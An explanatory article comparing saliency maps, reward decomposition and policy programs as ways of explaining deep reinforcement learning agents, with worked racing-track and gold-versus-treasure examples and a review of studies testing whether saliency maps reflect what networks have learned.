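# Reward decomposition and policy programs as alternatives to saliency maps for explaining deep reinforcement learning agents

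## What would it mean to explain a deep reinforcement learning agent?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error how to act. At each step the agent receives a description of its surroundings, the state, and takes an action. The surroundings then change, and the agent receives the new state and a number, the reward. The agent's rule for choosing an action in each state is its policy, and training aims to find a policy that collects as much reward as possible over time. In deep reinforcement learning, a neural network, which is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable weights, chooses the actions. Such agents can play video games and drive simulated cars well, but it is hard to find out why they take a particular action because nobody can read the reason from the weights.

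The usual tool for explaining a deep reinforcement learning agent is the saliency map, a heat map showing which parts of the input most change the network's output when altered. Two other methods give explanations in terms people already know. Reward decomposition splits the agent's expected reward into named types, such as progress and crashes. A policy program expresses the agent's policy in a small, readable programming language.

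### Rewards and Q-values

In an invented example, a car is driving on a two-lane racetrack. It is in the right lane, close to the finish, and can either stay there or swerve into the left lane. Crossing the finish line earns 100 points, scraping a barrier loses 10, and nothing else affects the score. The state is the car's position and the layout of the track ahead.

Most agents value a reward less the later it comes. Every step of delay multiplies it by a discount factor, γ, a number between 0 and 1. If γ is 0.9, then 100 points are worth 100 on the current step, 90 on the next and 81 on the one after that. The discounted total from step t onwards is the return:

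R_t = r_t + γ r_{t+1} + γ² r_{t+2} + …

A Q-value, written Q(s,a), is the return the agent can expect if it takes action a in state s and then follows its policy. Suppose the track bends to the left, so the left lane is shorter. Swerving gets the car over the line on the second step, so its Q-value is 0.9 × 100 = 90. Keeping to the lane takes three steps, so its Q-value is 0.9² × 100 = 81. The greedy policy always takes the action with the highest Q-value, so the car swerves. During training the agent also sometimes acts at random, because otherwise it might never learn the value of the other actions.

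The agent does not have to follow every course to its end to learn these numbers. Under the best possible policy, Q-values satisfy the Bellman equation, in which s′ is the next state and E stands for the average over chance events:

Q*(s,a) = E[ r + γ max_{a′} Q*(s′,a′) ]

Keeping to the lane on the bend earns no immediate reward and leaves the car two steps from the line, where the best Q-value is 90. The equation gives 0 + 0.9 × 90 = 81, as before. Q-learning, a standard training method, repeatedly moves its estimate of the left-hand side towards the right-hand side.

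The Q-values for a small track fit in a table, but a video game has far too many possible screens for that. In *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues (2013) trained a neural network, which they called a deep Q-network, to estimate the Q-values. It took in the last four frames of an Atari game, shrunk to 84 by 84 grey pixels, and output one Q-value for each action the game allowed. Using the same design and training settings for every game, the method beat all earlier approaches on six of seven games and a human expert on three. Based on the layer sizes in the paper, the network had roughly 680,000 weights.

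### What a single Q-value hides

Q-values show how strongly an agent prefers one action to another, but not why. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Reward Decomposition* (Juozapaitis, Koul and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a racing agent that swerves. The agent may be heading for the goal, which raises its reward, or avoiding an obstacle and the penalty for crashing.

The invented track can be changed without changing either Q-value, so the Q-values alone can't distinguish the two versions. In the new version, the track is straight, so both lanes reach the finish line on the second step, and a barrier at the line juts into the right-hand lane. Swerving is still worth 90. Keeping to the lane now brings the finish and the scrape on the same step, but it is still worth 0.9 × (100 − 10) = 81.

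| Track | Action | Q-value | Part from finishing | Part from scraping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bend | Swerve | 90 | 90 | 0 |
| Bend | Keep to lane | 81 | 81 | 0 |
| Barrier | Swerve | 90 | 90 | 0 |
| Barrier | Keep to lane | 81 | 90 | −9 |

Finishing and scraping are reward components, the named parts of a reward that is a sum. The last two columns hold their component values, written Q_c(s,a), which add up to the Q-value:

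Q(s,a) = Σ_c Q_c(s,a)

On the bend, the whole 9-point difference comes from finishing sooner, and on the barrier track it comes from the scrape. An ordinary agent never learns the values in these columns, because it is trained only on their sum.

Sometimes even the total reward no longer reflects the reason for an action. Mnih and colleagues replaced every positive reward with 1 and every negative reward with −1 during training to keep the scale of rewards the same across games. On the barrier track, a clean finish (100) and a scraped one (90) would both become 1, so swerving would no longer earn the agent more reward.

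Designers often already have the components of the reward. Juozapaitis and colleagues point to the video game Dota 2, where the reward for a learning agent summed more than ten quantities, including kills, deaths and net worth. *Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo* (2025) describes a racing project that prompts a language model to write the reward as separate named functions, each with a weight, so that people can evaluate and improve the parts later.

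### Input, reward and policy

Someone who wants to know why the car swerved can look in three places, one of which is the input. A saliency map colours the parts of the screen that affect the decision. Researchers make one by blurring or masking patches of the image and measuring how the output changes, or by calculating how sensitive the output is to each pixel. On the barrier track, the map would probably highlight the barrier, but it wouldn't show whether the network treats it as a hazard or as a landmark for the finish.

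An explanation can also describe the kinds of reward the agent expects to gain or lose by an action. For the barrier track, the explanation is that swerving avoids an expected loss of 9 points from scraping. This doesn't explain how the network recognised the barrier, which would require going back to the input.

The last place to look for an explanation is the policy, the rule that connects situations with actions. For the car it might be "if there is a barrier ahead in this lane, change lanes". Verma, Murali and colleagues (2018), in *Programmatically Interpretable Reinforcement Learning*, searched for such rules in a domain-specific language, a small programming language whose operations suit one kind of task. Their simulated racing car had 29 sensors, but the program they found for its acceleration reads only two, the car's position across the track and its engine speed, as anyone who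 can follow the code can see. The code doesn't show the rule's purpose, because it leaves out the rewards that made the rule a good one.

Two surveys with the main title *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* classify these methods differently. Milani, Topin and colleagues (2022) put the programs of Verma and colleagues in the same broad class as saliency maps, since both let a person ask what in the current state led to an action. Saulières (2026) classifies programs as explanations of the whole policy, and saliency maps and reward decomposition as explanations of single actions.

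### Scope and timing

Saulières distinguishes local explanations, which cover one decision, from global explanations, which cover the whole policy. Saliency maps and component values are local. This is a limitation for an agent that acts thousands of times before it reaches its goal, because a person might have to study hundreds of explanations and still miss the pattern. A program is global, and a person can also work out any single decision by following the code.

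Explanations can also be post-hoc or intrinsic. A post-hoc explanation comes from a separate method applied to an agent after training, while an intrinsic one comes from an agent designed to be readable. Most saliency maps are post-hoc, although Saulières counts 15 works that take them from an attention mechanism, a module inside the network that weights parts of the image. Reward decomposition fits neither class neatly, because the designer has to name the components before training, but each component's value comes from a neural network that is not itself readable.

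Papers classify programs differently. *TREX* (2026) lists them as intrinsic, along with decision trees, which choose an action through a series of yes-or-no tests. *STACHE* (2025) describes both as products of distillation, the fitting of a simpler model to imitate a trained network, and warns of gaps between the copy and the original. The right classification depends on whether the program or the network chooses the actions. A program that chooses them is itself the agent, so there is no gap. If the network chooses them and the program only describes it, every disagreement between the two is an error in the explanation. Verma and colleagues used a trained network to guide their search for programs, which could serve in either role.

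### Faithfulness and usefulness

Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation describes what the agent computes or does. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020), a paper on language-processing software, contrasts it with plausibility, which is how convincing people find the explanation. The paper argues that people cannot judge faithfulness by looking at an explanation, because anyone who understood the model well enough to judge would not need the explanation. It also warns against trusting a model merely because its makers call it inherently interpretable.

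An explanation can be faithful to what an agent does or to how it computes its decisions. When the explanation is itself a small model, such as a program, researchers can count how often it picks the same action as the network. Perfect agreement would make the program faithful to the network's behaviour, but it would not show that the network reaches its decisions in the same way unless one assumes that models which always agree must reason alike. Jacovi and Goldberg find that many existing tests rely on this assumption. They also expect every explanation to fail on some inputs because it is a simplification, so they want researchers to measure how faithful explanations are for particular tasks and kinds of input.

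Usefulness is how much an explanation helps people do tasks such as predicting the agent's actions or finding its faults. In *Objective Metrics for Human-Subjects Evaluation in Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, Gyevnar and Towers (2025) criticize researchers for too often asking people whether they liked or understood an explanation. They prefer to test whether people can predict the agent's next action or, after researchers have trained several agents on different rewards, pick an agent's goal from a list. Their term, actionability, means an explanation's ability to change human behaviour. A misleading explanation can also change behaviour, so usefulness depends on whether people do better as a result.

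An explanation can be useful without being faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that answers questions about a text and shows a heat map of the words it supposedly relied on. The map highlights random content words when the answer is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users learn to distrust answers whose maps highlight punctuation, so they make better decisions, although the maps have nothing to do with how the system reached its answers. Conversely, a printout of all 680,000 weights of a deep Q-network, with the order of operations, would be perfectly faithful but useless to almost anyone.

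Not everyone separates the two. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026), which concerns language models' explanations of their own answers, counts an explanation as faithful if it helps an observer predict the model's behaviour on related inputs. This definition can be turned directly into a test, but the result depends on the observer. The same policy program for the same agent could pass with a programmer and fail with someone who cannot read code. Separate measures are therefore safer for comparing methods as different as heat maps and code.

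### Where the comparison comes from

In *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019) altered Atari games to test what people concluded from saliency maps. They found that the maps were good for suggesting hypotheses about an agent but could not establish them. As alternatives, they named reward decomposition (Juozapaitis and colleagues) and policy programs (Verma and colleagues), which interpret behaviour in semantically meaningful terms, using concepts such as a crash or a position on the track rather than pixels. They gave this suggestion two sentences and did not test either alternative, so their experiments are evidence only about saliency maps.

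Saliency maps are still much more common than reward decomposition or policy programs. Saulières, who covers papers up to 2024, lists 32 works on saliency maps, 8 that use reward decomposition and 8 that express policies as programs. The figure for saliency maps is probably too low, because Saulières did not try to list them all. Of the program works, 3 learn the program directly and 5 fit it to an already trained agent. Another 27 works use decision trees, which are closely related to programs. Of the 238 papers that Saulières places squarely within explainable reinforcement learning, only 55 compared their explanations with those of another method, and only 55 tested them in a user study.

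## What do saliency maps show about an agent, and what do they fail to show?

Anyone making a saliency map has to decide how to change the input and how to measure the network's response. Different decisions can produce quite different maps for the same agent and frame.

### Gradients, blurs, masks and attention

Early work on deep reinforcement learning agents mostly used Jacobian saliency. The Jacobian is the table of derivatives of a network's outputs with respect to its inputs. For a single Q-value it has one entry per pixel, which gives the rate at which the Q-value would change if that pixel became slightly brighter:

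w = ∂Q(s,a) / ∂s

Some maps show the size of the derivative but not its sign, such as those in *Robust Dual View Deep Agent* (2018) for an agent in a shooting game. *Dueling Network Architectures for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Schaul and colleagues, 2015) presents Jacobian maps for a network that separately estimates the value of a state and the advantage of each action, meaning how much the action adds to or takes from that value. In the racing game Enduro, the value map highlighted the score and the road, particularly the horizon, where new cars appear. The advantage map was nearly blank until a car was directly ahead, when the choice of action began to matter.

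Derivatives are quick to calculate, but they describe tiny changes that may correspond to nothing in the game. Greydanus, Koul and colleagues (2017), in *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents*, object that changing a frame in the direction of the gradient tends to produce an unrealistic image. They blur a small patch instead. If I is the original frame, A is a blurred copy of it, and M is a mask that is strongest at the chosen point and fades to 0 around it, the altered frame is

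I′ = I ⊙ (1 − M) + A ⊙ M

where ⊙ means multiplying pixel by pixel. In Pong, a blur over the ball smears it, so the network has less exact information about where it is. The saliency of the point is

S = ½ ‖π(I) − π(I′)‖²

π(I) is a list of numbers, one per action, which the network converts into the probability of taking each action. The formula squares the change in each number, adds the squares and halves the total. These agents also had a second output that estimated the value of the state, and applying the same formula to it gives a second map. Greydanus and colleagues blurred only every fifth pixel in each direction, which required about 256 altered images per map for their 80-by-80 frames. They then enlarged the result to full size.

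Iyer, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Transparency and Explanation in Deep Reinforcement Learning Neural Networks*, work with whole objects. Their program finds each object by sliding a small stored picture of it across the frame. It then paints over the object in the background colour to make a new state, s_o, and calculates

w = Q(s,a) − Q(s_o,a)

A positive result means the object is "good", because its presence raises the Q-value, and a negative result means it is "bad". The blur score doesn't show this difference because squaring removes the sign.

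An attention map displays the weights from an attention module, so it needs no altered images, but the designer has to build the module into the network before training. A large weight shows that information from a region passed to the later layers, but not whether it raised or lowered any Q-value. *Neural architecture impact on identifying temporally extended Reinforcement Learning tasks* (2023) compares attention maps with blur maps of the same agent to test whether they highlight the same parts of the image.

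### Why this action and not another?

The blur and object scores can both highlight features that are irrelevant to the chosen action. *Explain Your Move* (Puri, Verma and colleagues, 2019) illustrates this with a chess position in which White's best move is a bishop move that traps a rook and a queen. White's own queen has no part in the plan, but both scores highlight it because removing it makes White's position much worse whatever the move. The paper's method, SARFA (Specific and Relevant Feature Attribution), is designed to find features that affect the chosen action in particular.

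SARFA first converts the Q-values into shares that add up to 1, and measures how much the share of the chosen action, â, falls when a feature is hidden:

P(s,â) = exp Q(s,â) / Σ_a exp Q(s,a)

Δp = P(s,â) − P(s′,â)

It then leaves out the chosen action and calculates shares for the remaining actions in the same way, written P_rem. If hiding the feature reshuffles these, its effect is not specific to the chosen action. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two sets of probabilities, gives the amount of reshuffling, and K turns it into a similarity between 0 and 1:

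D = Σ_{a≠â} P_rem(s′,a) ln [ P_rem(s′,a) / P_rem(s,a) ]

K = 1 / (1 + D)

The saliency is the harmonic mean of the two results, which is low if either of them is low:

S = 2KΔp / (K + Δp)

The barrier track from the previous section shows how the three scores differ. Suppose its rewards are ten times smaller, so reaching the finish gives 10 and a scrape gives −1. Suppose the car can also brake, which keeps it in place for one step. Swerving is then worth 9, keeping to the lane is worth 0.9 × (10 − 1) = 8.1, and braking is worth 0.9 × 9 = 8.1. With the barrier hidden, keeping to the lane also appears to be worth 9. Finally, suppose that hiding the finish line lowers the network's estimate for every action by 3.

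| Hidden feature | Q (swerve) | Q (keep to lane) | Q (brake) | Object score | Blur formula | SARFA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9 | 8.1 | 8.1 | – | – | – |
| Barrier | 9 | 9 | 8.1 | 0 | 0.405 | 0.24 |
| Finish line | 6 | 5.1 | 5.1 | 3 | 13.5 | 0 |

Hiding the barrier reduces the share of swerving from 0.552 to 0.416, so Δp is 0.136. The split between the other two actions goes from 0.5 each to 0.711 and 0.289, which makes D about 0.092 and K about 0.916. The harmonic mean of Δp and K is 0.24. The barrier is the whole reason for swerving, but its object score is 0 because hiding it changes the Q-value of the alternative and leaves the Q-value of swerving the same. The blur formula gives the barrier a score above 0, but the finish line's score is more than 30 times higher.

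These results are all correct. The finish line explains why the car's situation is worth so much, and the barrier explains why the car swerves, so a reader has to know whether a map explains the value of a situation or the choice of an action. The SARFA score also depends on the scale of the rewards. With the original rewards, which are ten times larger, the car would make the same choices for the same reasons, but the barrier's score would be 0.54.

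Puri and colleagues list further limits of SARFA. It works by hiding features, so it can't show the importance of something absent, such as an empty square in chess. Hiding a feature may also create an impossible state, such as a game of Pong with no paddle. Because SARFA tests features one at a time, it ignores how they depend on each other.

### From bright regions to explanations

People usually infer more from a saliency map than that a region is bright. Atrey and colleagues surveyed 90 papers and found 46 claims about agents, in 11 of the papers, that used saliency maps as evidence. In all 46 claims, researchers interpreted the bright regions as what the agent was focusing on. In 40 (87%) they also proposed an explanation of the agent's behaviour, but they gave further experimental evidence for only three (7%) of the 46.

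One untested explanation concerns the Pong agent of Greydanus and colleagues, which often won points with a shot its opponent could not return. While the agent was lining up this shot, the saliency map highlighted its own paddle and little else, not even the ball. Greydanus and colleagues inferred that the agent had learned a precise series of moves that worked because the opponent always behaved the same way. This may well be right, and playing the agent against a different opponent would have tested it.

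One of the three claims with further evidence was that an agent for the maze game Ms. Pac-Man had memorised positions, as its saliency maps suggested. The researchers placed an extra pellet next to a route from its training, and the agent kept to the route without eating it. Other claims would be hard to test. One paper claimed that an agent in the submarine game Seaquest shot a diver because it had "misunderstood" the diver as an enemy, and it is unclear what observation could prove this wrong.

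Atrey and colleagues recommend stating each claim in three parts: the salient concept, what the agent has learned about it, and the resulting behaviour. In Breakout, for example, the player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock bricks out of a wall. Strong agents often dig a tunnel through the wall so that the ball bounces around above it, and their saliency maps tend to be bright around the tunnel. The claim would be that bricks are salient, that the agent has learned to recognise a partly finished tunnel, and that it therefore moves the paddle to send the ball there. An experimenter can test this by moving the tunnel.

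### Changing the game instead of the picture

Most methods for making saliency maps are a kind of experiment, since they change the input and observe the result. Atrey and colleagues argue that this is usually the wrong experiment for testing claims about concepts. They distinguish the pixels on the screen, the game state (the program's internal record of where everything is) and the concepts people use to describe the game.

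| Intervention | Pixels | Game state | Concept of interest | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distortion | Change | Same | Same | Adding noise to the image |
| Semantics-preserving | Change | Change | Same | Reflecting the scene across a line of symmetry |
| Fat-hand | Change | Change | Change | Teleporting the agent to a new position |

Most saliency methods distort the image. Blurring the gap in the Breakout wall leaves the tunnel in the game unchanged, but produces a picture that the game would never draw. If the network's output changes, it might have lost information about the tunnel, or it might only be responding unpredictably to a smudge unlike anything in its training. The gap is also at once a tunnel, some missing bricks and a dark patch on one side of the screen, and blurring it doesn't show which of these matters to the agent.

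Atrey and colleagues tested saliency maps by changing the game state. They trained agents on Breakout and the maze game Amidar using Toybox, a set of rewritten Atari games that lets researchers place objects where they like. If an agent has learned a concept, the saliency should follow the objects that represent it when researchers move them.

In Breakout, they shifted the pattern of bricks sideways, including the tunnel. The tunnel became less salient when it moved left and more salient when it moved right. The paddle had been on the right, so they also moved the paddle and ball to the far left, but the original saliency pattern did not return. The tunnel's saliency depended heavily on its position, which counts against the claim that the agent had learned to aim at tunnels in general.

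The agent in Amidar has to travel along every passage of a maze while avoiding enemies. The score on the screen was often as salient as the player's figure, which suggested that the agent used the score to guide its route. Atrey and colleagues froze the displayed score, made it count down from 3,000, reset it to zero every few steps or replaced it with random numbers. They ran each version 50 times and recorded the first 1,000 steps. The changes reduced the agent's reward by varying amounts, usually because it died early, but the saliency of the score hardly changed. For object maps, the correlation between the changes in reward and saliency ranged from 0.041 to 0.274. The paper's text describes all but one of these correlations as insignificant, but its table gives p-values below 0.001 for three of the four. All four are weak, and the largest accounts for less than 8% of the variation.

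This result partly supports saliency maps. The maps indicated that the score mattered to the agent, and changing only the score did harm its play. But the maps couldn't show how the agent used the score, or which changes to it would do the most harm.

The last study tested the impression that enemies in Amidar become more salient as they approach the player, as one would expect of an agent that has learned to avoid them. Atrey and colleagues moved the salient enemies nearer to the player or further away. In the object maps, the correlation between distance and saliency was between −0.063 and 0.039 for the five enemies, and none was significant. In the blur maps, all five enemies were more salient when they were closer during ordinary play, with correlations from −0.19 to −0.32. But when the researchers moved the enemies, only one still showed a significant relationship, and it was weak (−0.126).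 Something else that varies with distance in ordinary play may have produced the pattern, and nobody could have discovered this by watching the maps.

The experiments show that claims which look obvious from the maps can be wrong, but they cover only two games and agents trained by a single method, so they cannot establish how often this happens.

### Do the maps depend on what the network has learned?

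When a claim based on a saliency map fails, either the map misrepresents the network or people have misread an accurate map. Huber, Limmer and André point out in *Benchmarking Perturbation-Based Saliency Maps for Explaining Atari Agents* (2022) that Atrey and colleagues' experiments can't separate these possibilities. Tests that don't involve human interpretation can at least show whether a map has anything to do with the network.

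The best known of these tests comes from research on image classifiers, in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018). Everything a network has learned is in its weights, so replacing them with random numbers should change the map. For the function f(x) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, the gradient map is the pair (w₁, w₂), so it necessarily changes with the weights and passes. In a deep network, an experimenter can randomise every layer at once, one layer at a time, or cumulatively from the output back towards the input. A second test compares the map with one from a network trained on randomly shuffled labels. *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024) reports that two popular variants of the gradient method, guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM, failed because their maps depended on neither the weights nor the training data.

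Failing such a test is not always conclusive. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Yona and Greenfeld, 2021) found that the outcome depends on the images. In its tasks, each image contained several objects, and only one determined the correct label. Guided backpropagation passed because it highlighted the right object for trained networks and gave visibly different maps for random ones.

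Huber and colleagues applied the cumulative test to agents. They trained deep Q-networks on Breakout, Space Invaders, Ms. Pac-Man and Frostbite, and made maps for 1,000 states of each game with five methods that alter the input. These included SARFA, the blur method of Greydanus and colleagues, and occlusion, which covers small squares in a plain colour and measures the fall in the Q-value of the chosen action. Most of the maps changed substantially as the weights became random. The main exception was the blur method, whose maps changed relatively little when the output layer was randomised. This is a serious fault, since the output layer has the most direct influence on which action the agent takes.

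To find the cause, Huber and colleagues changed one part of the method at a time. Covering the patches in black instead of blurring them made almost no difference. The original formula adds up the changes for all actions, and replacing it with one that uses only the chosen action made the maps depend much more on the weights. The fault was therefore in how the method measured the response, not in how it altered the image.

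Passing the test shows only that a map depends on the weights in some way. Huber and colleagues also checked whether the pixels that a map ranks highest have the most effect on the agent's output. They began with a completely obscured frame and uncovered 84 pixels at a time, about 1.2% of the image, starting with the highest ranked. The faster the output rose, the better the map's score. They measured both the Q-value of the chosen action and its advantage, defined here as that Q-value minus the average Q-value over all actions.

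No method was best throughout. In Ms. Pac-Man, with black covering the frame, occlusion scored 3.08 on the Q-value and SARFA 0.83. On the advantage, SARFA scored 1.70 and occlusion 1.23, while the original blur method scored 0.15, not far above the 0.06 for a map of random numbers. These scores fit the example of the invented track, where SARFA did not highlight the finish line because it affected all the actions equally. In a 2021 preprint of the same study, Huber and colleagues add that none of the SARFA maps they looked at highlighted the in-game score, though all the other methods regularly did.

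The results also depended on what covered the frame. These are average scores on the advantage in Ms. Pac-Man:

| Map | Frame covered in black | Frame covered in random noise |
|---|---|---|
| SARFA, hiding features with black | 1.70 | −0.74 |
| SARFA, hiding features with a blur | 0.23 | 1.12 |
| Random map | 0.06 | −0.22 |

A SARFA map made with black patches easily beat a random map when black covered the frame, but did worse than random when noise covered it. Such a map seems to show how sensitive an agent is to one kind of alteration, rather than how important each pixel is in general.

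### Saliency maps as a source of hypotheses

Despite these problems, saliency maps are easier to apply than reward decomposition or policy programs. Except for attention maps, they work on an existing agent without retraining it or searching for a program. Methods that alter the input don't need access to the network's weights. Puri and colleagues used one such method, SARFA, on Stockfish, a chess program that gradient methods don't work on.

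Saliency maps can also reveal faults that don't show in an agent's play. Greydanus and colleagues tested this by training agents with a known fault. They added a row of "hint pixels" to the top of the frames in three Atari games, with the brightest pixel giving away the move a strong agent would make. One group of agents learned to imitate the strong agent with these hints, and a control group did the same with random values in those pixels. Both groups played at or above human level, and the researchers couldn't tell them apart by watching them play. The saliency maps differed clearly in all three games, because the first group's maps highlighted the hints. Students who saw the maps were also better at picking out the more robust agent.

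A Ms. Pac-Man agent kept running into ghosts, and its saliency maps showed almost no response to them. This led Greydanus and colleagues to check the game's rewards, where they found no penalty for being caught by a ghost. The missing penalty probably explains the agent's behavior, but the maps alone did not show it.

*Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) is a more recent defence of saliency. Beylier, Selder and colleagues accept much of the criticism, including that explaining a few selected frames invites storytelling after the fact. Instead, they label the pixels of each object in a fixed set of 50 frames, add up the saliency on each object and average the results over the frames. This gives each object a share of what they call the agent's attention, although their agents have no attention module. Because the frames stay the same throughout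 training, any change in the shares must come from changes in the agent's weights. The researchers then compare agents trained under different conditions, repeat the analysis with other saliency methods and test the conclusions against behaviour.

Beylier and colleagues compared four training methods in Breakout. By the end of training, the bricks had about 60% of the saliency in agents trained with DQN and QR-DQN, which are based on Q-values, and about 20% in agents trained with A2C and PPO. This difference was not visible in the scores, as QR-DQN, A2C and PPO all reached about 400. When the bricks changed colour, the DQN and QR-DQN agents lost almost all their reward at some points in training, while the A2C and PPO agents played about as well as before. Changing the colour of the wall and the score display, which had little saliency, had no measurable effect on any of the agents. Maps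 made with three other saliency methods also showed the heavy reliance on bricks.

They also built a version of Pong with a second ball. In one variant, hitting the second ball earned no reward, and in another it did. In 100 trials per agent, each offering a choice between the balls, agents mostly went for the ball with the larger share of the saliency, and swapping the balls' colours did not change their preference. Agents for which the second ball was worthless still gave it some saliency and sometimes went for it, a habit that the score alone would not have revealed.

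The evidence from a third task is weaker. Agents controlling a simulated arm had to press coloured buttons, and they relied more on the arm's sensed position than on vision. Beylier and colleagues suspected that the agents had memorised where the buttons were. The buttons were more salient for new agents trained with moving buttons, but these agents also performed far worse, with an average score of −4.5 compared with 76.4. This comparison doesn't show what the original agents would have done if their buttons had moved.

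The brick experiment is better evidence because it used the maps to predict which agents would fail and what change would cause it. It shows that some agents depended on the colour of the bricks, but not what they used the bricks for. The method also needs someone to choose and label the objects in advance. Beylier and colleagues acknowledge that relations such as distance and speed are harder to label, and the claim about enemies in Amidar concerned a relation of this kind.

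## How does an agent learn a separate value for each kind of reward?

An ordinary agent learns only the sum of its component values, so a designer who wants each one separately has to change both the reward the agent receives and the values it learns.

After each action, the agent receives a vector reward, which is a list with one number for each reward component. On the barrier track, a car that crosses the finish line and scrapes the barrier receives (100, −10), whereas an ordinary agent would receive the sum, 90. An agent with a vector reward still tries to collect as much total reward as possible.

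Under a policy π, a component value is the expected return from one kind of reward:

Q_c^π(s,a) = E[ r_{c,0} + γ r_{c,1} + γ² r_{c,2} + … ]

The component values add up to the Q-value because the average of a sum equals the sum of the averages:

Σ_c Q_c^π(s,a) = E[ Σ_t γ^t Σ_c r_{c,t} ] = E[ Σ_t γ^t r_t ] = Q^π(s,a)

In *Value Function Decomposition for Iterative Design of Reinforcement Learning Agents*, MacGlashan, Archer and colleagues (2022) also prove this for weighted sums. If the designer counts scrapes double, the component value for scraping also counts double.

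The proof holds only if every component value uses the same discount factor and is computed for the same policy. If the value for finishing were computed for a car that keeps to its lane, and the value for scraping for a car that swerves, their sum would describe a car that does both at once. Some methods of learning component values mistakenly mix policies in this way.

### From faster learning to explanation

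Researchers first split rewards to help agents learn. *Orchestrated Value Mapping for Reinforcement Learning* (Fatemi and Tavakoli, 2022) describes an early algorithm, Q-decomposition, which Stuart Russell and Andrew Zimdars introduced in 2003. It divides an agent into subagents that each learn the values of actions for one part of the reward. An arbitrator adds up the subagents' values for each action and takes the action with the highest total. Russell and Zimdars showed that the resulting policy can be suboptimal if each subagent uses ordinary Q-learning, so they had the subagents learn from the actions the arbitrator chose.

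The hybrid reward architecture (HRA) makes learning easier but doesn't guarantee an optimal policy. *Hybrid Reward Architecture for Reinforcement Learning* (van Seijen, Fatemi and colleagues, 2017) introduced it as a network with a separate output, or head, for each component of the reward. A single component usually depends on only a few features of the state, so its value is simpler to learn than the total. In a test on a 10-by-10 grid, an agent had to collect five fruits placed at random among ten possible spots. With one head per spot, HRA did clearly better than a deep Q-network with the same layers.

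In Ms. Pac-Man, HRA scored 25,304 points, compared with 15,693 for a human player and 6,673 for the best earlier method. The improvement isn't due to decomposition alone, since van Seijen and colleagues also gave HRA a penalty for touching ghosts and much knowledge about the game. This knowledge included the objects' positions, but giving those to another method made little difference.

Van Seijen and colleagues argued that two very different sets of values can lead to the same greedy policy, so an agent might as well learn the easier set. This is reasonable if only the actions matter. But the values must be correct if they are used to explain the agent's decisions, even if incorrect values would produce the same actions.

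Erwig, Fern and colleagues applied reward decomposition to explanation in *Explaining Deep Adaptive Programs via Reward Decomposition* (2018). In their programs, the programmer leaves some decisions to reinforcement learning and labels each reward with its type. Their example agent gathers fruit on a grid where lightning strikes at random. It learns nine value components, one for each fruit's location and one for lightning, using Russell and Zimdars' method. The user study *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals* (2019) took its decomposition from this work. Juozapaitis and colleagues, some of whom had worked on the 2018 paper, then asked which learning method gives component values that are correct enough to explain an agent.

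### Three rules for the next action

Juozapaitis and colleagues compared three rules, all close relatives of Q-learning. The agent takes action a in state s, receives a reward r_c for each component and arrives in state s′. It then updates every component value:

Q_c(s,a) ← (1 − α) Q_c(s,a) + α [ r_c + γ Q_c(s′,a′) ]

The learning rate α, between 0 and 1, sets how far the old estimate moves towards the new one. The rules differ only in a′, the next action used to estimate the rest of the return.

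| Rule | Next action a′ | Policy that the component values describe |
|---|---|---|
| HRA | The best action for that component alone | A different policy for each component |
| drSARSA | The action the agent takes in training, which is sometimes random | The training policy |
| drQ | The action with the highest total over all components | The greedy policy |

The "dr" stands for "decomposed reward". SARSA is an older algorithm named after the sequence it learns from: state, action, reward, state, action. Juozapaitis and colleagues adapted the drQ rule from Jelle Kok and Nikos Vlassis's 2004 algorithm for teams of cooperating agents.

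An invented example with three actions shows how much the choice of a′ matters. Action L ends the episode with gold worth 10, and action R ends it with treasure worth 12. Action W is to wait, which earns nothing and leaves the agent where it is. The discount factor is 0.9, and the best action is R.

Under HRA, each component has its own best next action. For gold this is L, so waiting is worth 0.9 × 10 = 9 in gold. For treasure it is R, so waiting is worth 0.9 × 12 = 10.8 in treasure. The total for W is 19.8, above the 12 for R. But the agent can never collect both rewards, because taking either one ends the episode. It waits, returns to the same state with the same values, and so waits forever.

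Under drQ, R has the highest total, so both components use R as the next action. Waiting is worth 0 in gold and 10.8 in treasure, and the agent takes R.

For drSARSA, suppose that the agent explores 30% of the time by picking one of the three actions at random. It then takes R 80% of the time, and L and W 10% of the time each. If x is the gold value of waiting,

x = 0.9 × (0.1 × 10 + 0.8 × 0 + 0.1x)

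which gives x = 0.9 / 0.91, or about 0.99. The same method gives about 9.49 for treasure.

| Rule | Gold value of W | Treasure value of W | Total for W | Greedy action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HRA | 9 | 10.8 | 19.8 | W |
| drSARSA | 0.99 | 9.49 | 10.48 | R |
| drQ | 0 | 10.8 | 10.8 | R |

The drSARSA agent makes the right choice, but its component values for waiting include 0.99 of gold that the greedy policy never collects. People normally switch exploration off after training, so an explanation based on these values would describe a policy the agent no longer follows. With 10% exploration, the uncollected gold falls to 0.31. Juozapaitis and colleagues point out that designers can't simply keep reducing exploration, because an explanation also needs accurate values for the actions the agent rejects, and the agent learns those only by exploring.

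### Why HRA agents get stuck

Laroche, Fatemi and colleagues (2017), in *Multi-Advisor Reinforcement Learning*, call a state like this an attractor. With two rewards r₁ and r₂ and a discount factor γ, HRA gives waiting a value of γ(r₁ + r₂), so the agent waits whenever this is more than the larger reward. With rewards of 10 and 12, it waits for any γ above 12/22, or about 0.55. This happens because HRA picks the best action for each component before adding the values. The sum of several maximums is never less than the maximum of the sum, so the error is always an overestimate of future value.

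An agent can get stuck even if it has no action for waiting. In another of their examples, the agent has a wall to its south and a fruit two moves away in each of the other three directions. Moving towards one fruit takes the agent further from the other two. With a discount factor of 0.9, HRA values a move towards a fruit at 0.9 + 2 × 0.9³ = 2.36 and a bump into the wall at 3 × 0.9² = 2.43, so the agent keeps walking into the wall.

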